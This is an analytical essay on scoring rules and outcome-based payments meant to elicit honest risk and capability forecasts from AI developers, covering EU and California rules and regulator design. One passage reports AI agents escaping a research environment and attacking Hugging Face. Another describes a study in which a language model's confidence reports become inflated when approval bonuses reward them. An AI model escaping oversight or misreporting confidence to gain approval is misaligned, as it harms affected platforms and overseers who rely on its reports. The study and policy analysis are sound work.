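# Payments that depend on outcomes as a way to get honest forecasts from AI developers about their own models

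## What AI developers forecast about their own models, and what a wrong forecast costs

An outcome-based payment is one whose size the parties can work out only after observing some event. Economists call it an ex post contingent payment. Examples include insurance claims, royalties, wagers and sales commissions. Anyone who agrees to such a payment reveals something about what they expect, and economists and statisticians have long used this to get honest forecasts from people who know more than those asking them.

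Companies that build AI models have this kind of inside knowledge. Governments, insurers and the public want to know what a developer's next model will be able to do and how likely it is to cause harm. The developer is usually best placed to answer, because it sees its unreleased models, training plans and failed tests before anyone else does. Its answer is a self-forecast, a stated prediction about its own future products, results or risks. The developer also has a stake in that answer, meaning whatever it gains or loses apart from any payment for the forecast. Whether a later payment can keep the forecast honest despite that stake depends on how the payment works and what the developer stands to gain.

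### Three self-forecasts and who checked them

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI systems working "on the level of a research intern" by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would keep a skilled researcher busy for "a few days".

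OpenAI made the forecast, wrote that definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Its own AI classifier judged whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the post's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary.

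The claim may still be true, but "the level of a research intern" could be measured in many ways. Someone betting against the forecast in October 2025 would have wanted a written settlement measure first, meaning the test, event or figure that decides what each side pays.

OpenAI has also made a forecast that went against its own interest. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top grade in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments, and in the following week the computing power it allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models of that class fell by a further 59.2%. A company has little reason to invent a finding that sets back its own work, so outsiders can give this one more weight than the intern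 announcement. The extra weight should depend on the size of the setback, which was smaller than the 59.2% drop suggests because OpenAI filled about 85% of the gap with other models.

An outside event tested a third set of statements, about safeguards. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to give up any profits from the practices in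 question, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the still unproven claims succeed, the company will pay for what it said about its safeguards, but only after the harm and a court case, and under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

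### What the rules ask for, and the price of an error

The most detailed duty to forecast is in the EU, where the AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can meet these obligations by following a Code of Practice or in another way, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code must sort the main risks from its models into tiers, defined by what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced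 models, has published a template with a section for these timelines.

Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. This estimate matters because a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company chooses the acceptable level itself but must do so beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards this requirement as the critical safeguard because it prevents a company from loosening its standard just before a release.

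An outsider would struggle to score much of this afterwards. A risk estimate may be a single word such as "moderate". The Code treats information about future developments as "subject to change", and the AI Office, the Commission body that receives it, must keep it confidential. A company's forecasting record does affect the safety margin that signatories have to leave, which must allow for, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. In principle a developer with a poor record should leave a wider margin, but the developer sets the margin itself.

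The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, including by supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. On a plain reading, a careful forecast that turns out wrong would draw no fine, while a dishonest one could cost a company with €20 billion in turnover as much as €600 million. But the Commission would have to show intent or negligence, and the company itself holds the best evidence of what it believed.

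California's law requires less and carries smaller penalties. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not require companies to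 estimate the probability of such an incident.

The same law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would therefore pay at most 0.2% of one year's revenue for a provable lie and nothing for an honest and reasonable error.

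Penalties for false statements can also lead companies to say less. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought the penalty was a net gain if developers are required to say sufficiently detailed things about catastrophic risk. That condition seems right, but a law that requires no numbers meets it only in part, because a company can hardly be caught lying about a probability it never gave.

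In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sets of if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays the model if they are not. Forecasts help with planning, since a company that expects the capability in two years knows how long it has to build the protections. But the commitment depends on tests of models that already exist, so a bad forecast leads to a scramble or a delay, not to a penalty as such. SB 53 has since added a sanction, again of up to $1 million, for large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks.

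### GovAI's proposal to test developers' predictions

Even an honest developer may not know much about what its models will be able to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described predicting a model's abilities before training as "a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) quote him in *Declare and Justify*, where they argue that regulators rely on forecasts whose accuracy nobody has established. They write that evaluators could earn trust through a good track record, but that no such records existed at the time, and that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

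In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes a "prediction evaluation" to test how well a developer understands its model. In his main example, a developer applies for permission to release a model and gives the regulator its test results. The regulator then builds a second set of tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs. In a monitored setting where nobody can run these tests on the model, the regulator describes them in detail and asks the developer to predict whether the model will succeed on each one. Somebody then runs the tests, and the regulator counts the correct predictions.

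A developer that scores close to 50%, no better than a coin toss, has shown that it does not understand how its model's behaviour carries over to new situations. The regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better. Chan also suggests a tougher test, which compares the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts worse than that group probably does not understand its model deeply.

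The main advantage is speed. Nobody has to wait until March 2028 to learn who was right, and one session could produce many predictions with known answers. Chan acknowledges that it may be simpler to run more tests and skip the predictions, and that perhaps nobody can predict test results well, in which case scores would hardly differ between developers.

He also thinks a developer will overestimate everything if it expects a regulator to punish underestimates more heavily. A regulator may want to do this because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse for society than overestimating it. He suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, or looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

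Yes-or-no answers also leave out how confident the developer is. A developer that is 55% sure of a result and one that is 99% sure both answer yes and get the same score. Anyone deciding whether to allow a release needs the probability and a reason to believe it.

### Why an unpaid announcement is weak evidence

A fictional developer has finished a model. A regulator will allow its release only if the developer forecasts at most a 10% chance (the release limit) of a specified harmful event, such as a cyberattack by the model that does a stated amount of damage within a year. The developer privately believes the chance is 30%, but release is worth $1 billion to it.

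A developer that believes the chance is 30% gets nothing if it says so and $1 billion if it says 10%, and it will never have to pay for the understatement. A developer that believes the chance is 5% would also give a number below the limit. Suppose the regulator initially thinks it is equally likely to be facing either developer. Its own estimate of the risk is then the average of 5% and 30%, or 17.5%. Both developers would say 10%, so hearing that number leaves the regulator's estimate at 17.5%. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk because sending it carries no penalty, whether or not it is true. When every sender wants the listener to believe the same thing, the listener learns nothing from it.

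Investors, on the other hand, reward high forecasts of capability. An August report put AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It is unclear how much of that investment depends on forecasts, but a company raising money on this scale has a strong incentive to sound confident about its next model rather than publish a modest forecast.

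Public announcements have some value as forecasts. A company that addresses investors and regulators in the same post has less room to tell one group that its model is capable and the other that it is harmless, since a model that can do a researcher's work can probably also do some harm. Naming a date, such as March 2028, also puts some of the company's reputation at risk. But damage to reputation is only loosely tied to accuracy, and a company that chooses how its forecast is judged can usually avoid it.

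### A payment that rewards the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the observed outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if a forecaster with no other stake in the outcome expects to earn the most by stating its true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule.

Write *r* for the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With a maximum payment of $1 million, the quadratic rule pays

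$1 million × [1 − (*x* − *r*)²].

The contract pays the forecaster less the further the forecast is from what happened. It could be offered to someone who, like the fictional developer, believes the chance is 30%, but who has no stake in the release.

| Stated chance | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment at a true belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
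| 10% | $190,000 | $990,000 | $750,000 |
| 30% | $510,000 | $910,000 | $790,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

The last column weights the two payments by 0.3 and 0.7. Honesty comes out on top, and a little algebra shows that it always will. If the true belief is *p*, the expected payment as a share of the maximum is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

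The forecaster controls only *r*, which appears only in the last term. That term is a square with a minus sign in front, so it is at most zero, and it equals zero only when *r* equals *p*. The argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average amount of money.

The squares matter because a rule without them can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose the rule paid $1 million × *r* if the event happens and $1 million × (1 − *r*) if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would earn $580,000 on average by reporting 30%, but $700,000 by reporting 0%. This rule is not proper, because the forecaster earns the most by reporting something other than its true belief.

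The quadratic rule also rewards further testing. Suppose testing would show whether the chance is really 5% or 55%, with each equally likely. An honest forecaster who runs the tests expects to be paid $852,500 instead of $790,000, so it gains from testing if the tests cost less than $62,500. Chan wanted prediction evaluations to reward this kind of effort.

However, the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, so small lies cost very little. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but reports 10% loses $40,000 on average.

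### What can spoil the payment

The proof assumes a forecaster with no stake, but a developer making forecasts about its own model has a very large one. This creates three separate problems that need different remedies.

**A developer may have a stake in the decision that its forecast determines.** The fictional developer's release depends on its forecast, so it misreports, giving up $40,000 in expected score for a release worth $1 billion. Signatories of the EU Code have a weaker form of this incentive when they estimate the risk that determines whether they may proceed, as does any developer whose licence depends on a prediction evaluation.

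**A stake in the outcome itself.** Suppose the harmful event would cost the developer $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, whatever it had forecast. A company that cares only about its average result still does best with the truth, because its forecast doesn't change that loss. A more cautious company might overstate the risk, because a higher forecast pays more if the event happens, which acts as a kind of insurance. But if the event would bankrupt the company, any payment that follows goes to its creditors, and only the "does not happen" column counts for its owners. In that column, a forecast of 30% earns $910,000 and a forecast of 0% earns $1 million, so the owners prefer to forecast zero. Fines have a similar problem, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this limited liability, and it makes honest forecasts of catastrophe especially hard to obtain through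 payments.

Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer can influence the outcome it forecasts. It can add or remove safeguards, and it can put more staff and computing power behind a target it has announced. OpenAI's March 2028 date, for example, is a plan as much as a prediction. This influence is welcome when a developer forecasts a low risk and then works to make the forecast true. But the quadratic rule pays the full $1 million for correctly forecasting either certain harm or certain safety, so a forecaster who can influence events may gain by making the harm certain. A developer may also be able to directly manipulate the measure that determines its payment. Chan mentions the crudest way in a footnote, where a company that runs the test evaluations itself could adjust the results to fit its predictions.

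## A scored forecast that decides whether a model is released

The fictional developer gives up $40,000 of expected score to win a release worth $1 billion. A regulator could make the score larger, but it would have to be far larger.

### The price of an honest report

Let *w* be the scale of the quadratic rule ($1 million in the earlier table), *V* the value of release to the developer, and *t* the release limit. A developer that believes the chance of harm is *p* but states *r* loses *w*(*p* − *r*)² on average.

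If *p* is above *t*, the developer has two options worth considering. It can state *p* and go without the release, or it can state exactly *t* and collect *V*. Stating less than *t* would cost more and bring nothing extra. The lie therefore pays whenever

*V* > *w*(*p* − *t*)².

In the example, *p* − *t* is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so *w* must be at least $1 billion ÷ 0.04, or $25 billion, to keep the forecast honest. That is 25,000 times the scale of the $1 million rule.

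The regulator could avoid paying out such sums itself by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, which would not change the incentives. It could even turn the scheme into a charge of *w*(*x* − *r*)². But a developer that honestly stated 30% would then owe $2.25 billion if nothing happened and $12.25 billion if the harm occurred. That averages $5.25 billion for a model it may not be allowed to release, so it would rather not apply. A scheme that developers can refuse has to leave them at least as well off as they would be without it, which economists call the participation condition. Meeting that condition here means that somebody else must put up several billion dollars.

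Some developers would still lie, because lying benefits any developer whose belief is above the limit by less than the square root of *V*/*w*. That distance shrinks slowly as *w* grows.

| Scale of the score (*w*) | Beliefs at which a developer falsely states 10% |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Everything above 10% |
| $5 billion | 10% to about 55% |
| $25 billion | 10% to 30% |
| $100 billion | 10% to 20% |
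| $2.5 trillion | 10% to 12% |

No finite *w* brings the distance to zero. But as *w* rises, the developers who still lie matter less, because when the limit is 10%, releasing a model with a 12% risk is a much smaller mistake than releasing one with a 30% risk.

### How false reports can still produce the right decision

A regulator that only wants to make the right decision may not need true reports. It can announce a stricter limit than the one it has in mind and allow for the lie. If the announced limit is *s*, a developer will state *s* whenever its belief is no more than √(*V*/*w*) above it. So the regulator sets

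*s* = *t* − √(*V*/*w*),

and the developers that get through are the ones with beliefs up to *t*.

Take *w* = $400 billion. The square root is then 0.05, and the regulator announces a limit of 5%. A developer that believes the probability is 3% reports 3% and may release its model. One that believes it is 8% reports 5%, which costs it $360 million in expected score but gains it $1 billion from the release. For one that believes it is 12%, reporting 5% would cost $1.96 billion, so it reports 12% and the regulator blocks the release. Every decision is the same as if the regulator knew what the developers believed and applied the 10% limit.

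Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that some such shift works for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only a truthful report gets the best expected score), provided the reward for approval is not too large. They write mainly about AI agents that must report their confidence before acting, but also mention a regulator approving self-reported risk assessments. In their main example, a supervisor wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 times the scale of the score. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so the supervisor adds 30 percentage points to the threshold and requires a stated chance of 70%. Agents whose true chance of success is between 40% and 70% then all state exactly 70%.

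The supervisor doesn't need to know how many good and bad agents there are, which is an advantage for a regulator facing a new technology. But it needs the right formula for its scoring rule. Under another rule that Lovén and Tarkoma try, the correct bar in the same example is about 62%, and a supervisor that kept the bar at 70% would reject agents it wanted to approve.

The limit can also be gradual. With *w* at $400 billion, the regulator could approve every model with a stated risk of 5% or less, none above 7.5%, and a falling share in between, perhaps by lottery. The same developers would be approved as under a sharp limit. The share approved has to fall at least that steeply, or some acceptable developers would find it cheaper to state a risk between 5% and 7.5% and accept the chance of rejection.

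### When the shifted limit fails

A stated probability can't go below zero, so the shift can't be larger than *t*. This means *w* must be at least *V*/*t*², which is $100 billion in the example. At $25 billion, even an announced limit of 0% would admit developers who believe the probability of harm is as high as 20%. The required *w* grows quickly as the acceptable risk falls, reaching $10 trillion for a 1% limit. Regulators would presumably want limits well below 10% for the worst harms, so the method is weakest for those harms.

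The developer must also be able to pay. If the regulator runs the $400 billion scheme as a charge, a developer that forecasts a 5% chance of harm owes $361 billion if the harm happens. Few companies could pay that much, and limited liability would cap their loss below the charge, so the formula would no longer reliably reward an honest forecast.

The regulator also has to know *V*. Suppose it announces the 5% limit because it thinks release is worth $1 billion. If release is really worth $4 billion, developers with beliefs up to 15% will release their models. If it is worth $250 million, those with beliefs above 7.5% won't. Developers have a reason to understate *V*, since a lower *V* leads the regulator to announce a looser limit. The value also differs between models, and Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that in some cases of this kind no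 single limit sorts everyone correctly. More capable models will often be both more valuable and more dangerous, in which case the models wrongly released will tend to be the ones the regulator most wanted to stop.

Even when the release decisions are right, the reports mislead anyone else who relies on them. Developers who put the probability anywhere from 5% to 10% all report 5%, and no one can recover their actual beliefs from those reports. An insurer that based its premium on that number could charge half of what it should.

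### Why any reward for approval spoils the score

Replacing the sharp limit with a gradual link between forecast and decision would still leave developers with a reason to misreport. Lovén and colleagues prove that when a reward that varies smoothly with the report is added to a strictly proper scoring rule, the combination is strictly proper only if the reward is the same for every report. A sharp limit, which their proof treats separately, has the same effect on any developer whose honest forecast is close enough to it.

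The reason is that a small lie barely lowers the developer's expected payment. Halving the lie cuts that loss to a quarter, but it cuts the gain from a better chance of approval only by about half, provided that chance has any slope at the honest forecast. A small enough lie therefore always gains the developer more than it loses. The basic conflict between honest forecasting and a stake in the decision was already known. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how a decision-maker that knows the expert's stake can cancel it with compensation.

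For the quadratic rule, Lovén and colleagues also work out the size of the lie. When approval matters little compared with the score, the report moves away from the truth by approximately

(*V* ÷ 2*w*) × slope,

where the slope is how fast the chance of approval rises as the stated risk falls. Suppose a regulator approves a model with probability 1 − *r*, so that a stated risk of 30% gives a 70% chance of release. The slope is 1. With *V* at $1 billion and *w* at $25 billion, every developer shades its forecast by two percentage points, and the fictional one states 28%.

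A regulator that knows *V* and *w* can add the two points back. But this rule would still release the fictional developer's model 72% of the time, even though the risk is three times what the regulator wants to accept. Both papers prove that no straight-line approval rule of this kind can sort developers as well as a regulator would like. The rules that sort them perfectly lead a range of developers to report the same false number.

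A regulator would need many forecasts to detect the shading from a developer's record. If a developer keeps stating 10% when the true probability is 30%, harms will eventually be too frequent to fit its forecasts. A general bound in the same paper implies that about 150 comparable forecasts are enough to detect a gap of 20 points with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. A test designed for these two probabilities would need only about 40, but a company that releases four major models a year would take ten years to make that many forecasts. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of forecasts needed.

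All of this assumes that the regulator can observe the outcome whether or not it approves the release. It can if the forecast concerns a test result, or harm from a model that the company goes on using internally. But if the harm can come only from release, a regulator that blocks the model will never learn whether the 30% forecast was right. As Lovén and colleagues recount, Chen and co-authors showed in 2014 that forecasters who care only about their score have a reason to be honest again if the decision-maker commits to taking every option with some probability and adjusts the scores to match. A regulator that did this would occasionally have to release a model that it believed to be dangerous, and the developer would still have its $1 billion stake.

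### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model. They gave it 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, 30 factual questions and 30 coding problems. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task. The researchers calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model had assigned to the words in it.

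For each task, a program then picked the answer with the highest total score, which was a quadratic score for accuracy plus a bonus for confidence at or above an approval threshold. The researchers ran all 540 combinations of six settings for the number of answers to choose from, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

Without a bonus, picking the best of 32 answers instead of taking the first cut the average squared error of the stated confidence by 50.3%, an effect size of 1.31 standard deviations. With 32 answers, the largest bonus raised the error by 41.2% over no bonus, an effect size of 1.10. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model was usually too unreliable to deserve approval at a 70% threshold, 65.8% of the picked answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% when the program had only one answer. Overconfidence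 rose with the bonus and then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a sharp threshold, because going further above it gains nothing.

The paper's largest effect size, 5.35, compares overconfidence on those difficult tasks with overconfidence on the rest, and it deserves much less weight. It mostly reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions. The researchers warn that their method exaggerates it, and they found an even larger difference (6.47) when the program picked answers at random. They also changed two of the five tests they had set in advance, though they disclosed this and archived both versions. Repeating the procedure on two other small models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, led to the same conclusion on all five tests, but with weaker evidence that overconfidence rises steadily with the bonus.

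A more basic limitation is that the program was built to reward confidence above the threshold, so some forecasts were almost certain to cluster there. The model itself never learned to exaggerate, and the researchers say it is still an open question whether the same patterns appear when models are trained on such a reward.

The effect sizes don't measure how companies would behave, but the mechanism may carry over quite well. A developer could commission 32 honest internal risk assessments with slightly different assumptions, then submit the one that best combines a defensible method with a number below the limit. The formula assumes only that management weighs the score against the release when choosing what to submit, which is probably truer of a company than of a language model. However, lawsuits, whistleblowers and damage to its reputation also deter a company from lying, and the formula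 leaves these out.

One of the paper's remedies is to separate the part of an AI system that acts from the part that reports confidence, and to reward the reporting part only for accuracy. A company could do something similar with a forecasting team that has no shares and no bonus tied to release. The team would have to know as much as the people building the model, and it would need protection from managers who have a stake in the release.

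### A cautious forecaster hedges

A developer may also have a stake in the harm, such as the $5 billion loss in the earlier example. A risk-averse developer can then use the score as insurance.

Kadane and Winkler set out the problem in 1988. A scoring rule reveals a belief reliably only under what Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, citing them, call the "no stake" condition: the forecaster's income must not depend on the event except through the score. The reasoning is that people maximise the usefulness of money and not the amount, and an extra dollar is more useful to someone who has just suffered a loss. Under the quadratic rule, the best report *r* satisfies

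*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*,

where *m* is the usefulness of an extra dollar if the event happens divided by its usefulness if the event does not happen. Without a stake, and with a small score, *m* is about 1 and the report is true. With a stake, the regulator sees only *r* and can't tell how much of it is belief and how much is a need for cash.

Suppose the developer is worth $10 billion, the harm would halve that, and an extra dollar is twice as useful to the developer when it is half as rich, so *m* is 2. If the score is small and the developer ignores the value of release, it will report 46% when it believes the chance of harm is 30%. When it believes the chance is 6%, which should pass the 10% limit, it will report 11%.

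The distortion is reversed for someone who gains from the event. A cautious company that expects a large profit from reaching a technical milestone would understate its chance of success, because a low forecast pays best if the company misses the milestone. This would offset some of the hype in capability forecasts, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

It is hard to say how cautious companies are. Shareholders who own many different stocks can spread the risk of one firm's disaster, so they may want the firm to base its decisions on the average outcome. But the executives who sign the forecast often have their jobs and much of their wealth tied to that one firm.

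### What people do in the laboratory

Armantier and Treich tested these effects with dice, which let them compare each report with a known probability. Participants stated the chances of various outcomes from rolling two ten-sided dice, and a quadratic rule determined their pay. The experiment had a control group and six treatments. One treatment made the payments for accuracy larger, and another made them hypothetical. Two gave participants a small or large financial stake in the event, and two let them bet on it at lower or higher returns.

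Participants with a bonus riding on the event reported significantly lower probabilities for it, as the theory of hedging predicts. When they could bet, those who staked more on an event also gave more biased reports about it. The directions of these effects generally matched the theory for people who dislike risk, but the sizes did not always. More troubling, the theory also implies that when forecasters can bet, their best report is the same over some range of beliefs. A developer that can buy insurance against a harm, or trade in markets that would react to it, is in a similar position.

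Under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk tend to shade their reports towards 50%, because this narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Larger payments made this bias worse, while hypothetical payments produced less bias but more noise. This matters for the release limit because the obvious way to outweigh a $1 billion stake is to raise the scale of the score. At a scale of $25 billion, the score would itself be one of the developer's largest gambles. Armantier and Treich (2013) conclude in the published version, *Eliciting beliefs*, that such distortions raise concerns about using scoring rules to recover true beliefs.

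Economists have tried to stop dislike of risk from distorting forecasts by paying forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. In theory, anyone who wants the prize should then tell the truth, however much they dislike risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this method in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by asking participants to report probabilities they had already been given. When participants were told exactly how the rule paid, more than 40% of their reports were false, and most of the false reports were too close to 50%. Participants were more truthful when the researchers withheld the payment details.

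A regulator can't keep the payment rule secret, because a company with billions of dollars at stake will insist on knowing how it works. The company will also hire people to work out the best report, so it should make fewer of the mistakes ordinary participants make. But those people would also work out how far to distort the forecast to get the model released, or how to use the payments as insurance.

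## Paying the developer for decisions that go against it

A regulator that knows what release is worth to a developer can remove the reason for lying instead of correcting for it. Boutilier worked out which payments do this. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and she asks a weather forecaster for the odds. The owner of a banquet hall will pay him a small kickback if she moves the ceremony there. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain whenever the kickback is worth more than the score he gives up. But if the mayor deducts the kickback from his pay whenever she books the hall, his total earnings depend only on his score.

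### The compensation rule

The mayor has to work out what the forecaster gains from each decision and choose a proper scoring rule. She then pays

payment = score − the forecaster's own gain from the decision taken.

The payment is the score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. The forecaster also keeps that gain, so its total is just the score. Boutilier proves that honesty is always the forecaster's best choice only if the payment plus the forecaster's own gain adds up to a proper scoring rule.

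The fictional developer gains $1 billion from release and nothing from refusal, so the regulator charges it $1 billion on release and adds a score. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change the developer's incentives, so the regulator could instead pay the developer $1 billion on refusal and charge nothing on release.

With compensation, the score can be small. Even at a scale of $1 million, the fictional developer loses $40,000 on average by stating 10%, and that is enough to keep it honest because it ends up with the same $1 billion, or the same zero, whatever the regulator decides. Keeping this developer honest without compensation took a scale of $25 billion, and some developers closer to the limit still lied. Now they all report what they believe, and an insurer can use the numbers too.

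The regulator doesn't have to publish its release limit. It only has to promise to deduct whatever the developer gains, whichever decision it makes, and the developer must be able to check afterwards what the regulator decided.

### Who bears the $1 billion

| Scheme | Developer's gain if released | Developer's gain if refused | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $1 billion | $0 | Nobody |
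| Charge on release | $0 | $0 | Developers of released models |
| Payment on refusal | $1 billion | $1 billion | The public, for each refused model |

In the last two rows, the score is added to the charge or payment. Any combination of the two also works if the charge on release and the payment on refusal add up to $1 billion, such as $500 million each.

Boutilier has two versions of the participation condition. Under the weaker one, an honest forecaster must not expect to pay to forecast. Under the stronger one, it must do at least as well as it would under its favourite decision, so that it never prefers to stay silent and hope for that decision. The payment on refusal meets both conditions and the charge on release meets neither. A regulator that can ban unlicensed releases could still impose the charge, since a developer that doesn't take part can't release its model. But the charge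 takes the whole value of the release, so nobody would have a reason to build the model.

Paying on refusal has the opposite problem, because a developer could build a model in order to have it refused and collect $1 billion. The payment may also be more than the refusal is worth. If the chance of harm is 30%, refusal saves the public more than $1 billion on average only if the harm would cost more than about $3.3 billion. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's law, refusal saves $300 million on average.

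Compensation costs less when the developer and the regulator partly agree. Suppose the developer would lose $5 billion if its released model caused the harm, and could pay it. It would then expect to gain from release only if it believed the chance of harm was below 20%. A developer that believes the chance is 30% would rather not release, so the regulator owes it nothing for a refusal. The two disagree only when the developer's belief is between 10% and 20%, and the cheapest rule then pays the developer what it expected to gain from release. For a belief of 15%, that averages $250 million. This rule only removes the gain from lying, so the regulator would still add a small score-based payment to make honesty strictly better for the developer.

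### A stake that the regulator knows only roughly

In practice the regulator has to estimate the $1 billion. Boutilier shows that if it knows each of the developer's possible gains to within a range of width δ, the developer can profit by at most 2δ from lying. The bound falls to δ if the regulator always uses the same point in the range, such as the bottom. The scoring rule then limits how far the developer can profitably misstate its forecast.

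Suppose release is really worth $1.2 billion and the regulator assumes $1 billion. The remaining stake is $200 million, and with *w* at $25 billion a lie pays as long as the developer's belief is above the limit by less than

√($0.2 billion ÷ $25 billion) ≈ 0.09.

Developers that believe the chance is from 10% to about 19% will state 10%, and the one that believes it is 30% will tell the truth. At a scale of $1 million, every developer that believes the chance is above the limit would lie. So a large score is needed again if the estimate is wrong, although a scale of $5 billion would now be enough to make the developer that believes 30% tell the truth.

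Overpaying the developer for a refusal keeps safe models off the market. If release is worth only $800 million, the developer gains $200 million more from refusal than from release. At the same $25 billion scale, developers who believe the risk is between about 1% and 10% will claim that it is just above the limit.

Boutilier answers that lies near the limit do little damage, because a regulator that is nearly indifferent between two decisions loses little by taking the wrong one. He also suggests making lies expensive only near the limit, where they can change the decision. A simple way to do this is a compulsory bet, in which any developer that states more than 10% must accept a contract that pays it $2.25 billion if the harm happens and costs it $250 million if it doesn't. The contract breaks even at exactly 10%, and a developer that believes *p* expects to make $2.5 billion × (*p* − 0.1)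 from it. With $200 million of uncompensated stake, only developers with beliefs between 10% and 18% would lie. That range is slightly narrower than under the quadratic rule at ten times the scale, but the regulator learns only which side of the limit the developer's forecast is on.

Asking the developer what release is worth to it doesn't solve the problem. If the regulator pays on refusal, a developer that expects refusal will exaggerate the value, and if the regulator charges on release, a developer that expects release will understate it. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that no scheme can generally get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. The regulator would have to rely on outside evidence, such as revenue from earlier models or the terms investors accepted before and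 after a release. That evidence will miss some of the value, since being first to market may be worth more to a developer than the model's own sales, and the regulator's estimate will probably be off by more than 20%.

### Nobody sees what a refused model would have done

The mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, and Boutilier's rule depends on her finding out. A regulator that refuses a model has no outcome to observe, so it can't score the forecast that led to the refusal. The compulsory bet has the same problem, because it applies only to models that the regulator then refuses.

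Paying only when the model is released gives even a forecaster with no stake in the release a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the regulator hires an independent evaluator under the $1 million quadratic rule but can pay only if the model is released. If the evaluator believes the chance of harm is 30% and says so, the regulator refuses the model and the evaluator gets nothing. If it reports 10% instead, the regulator approves the model and the evaluator expects $750,000.

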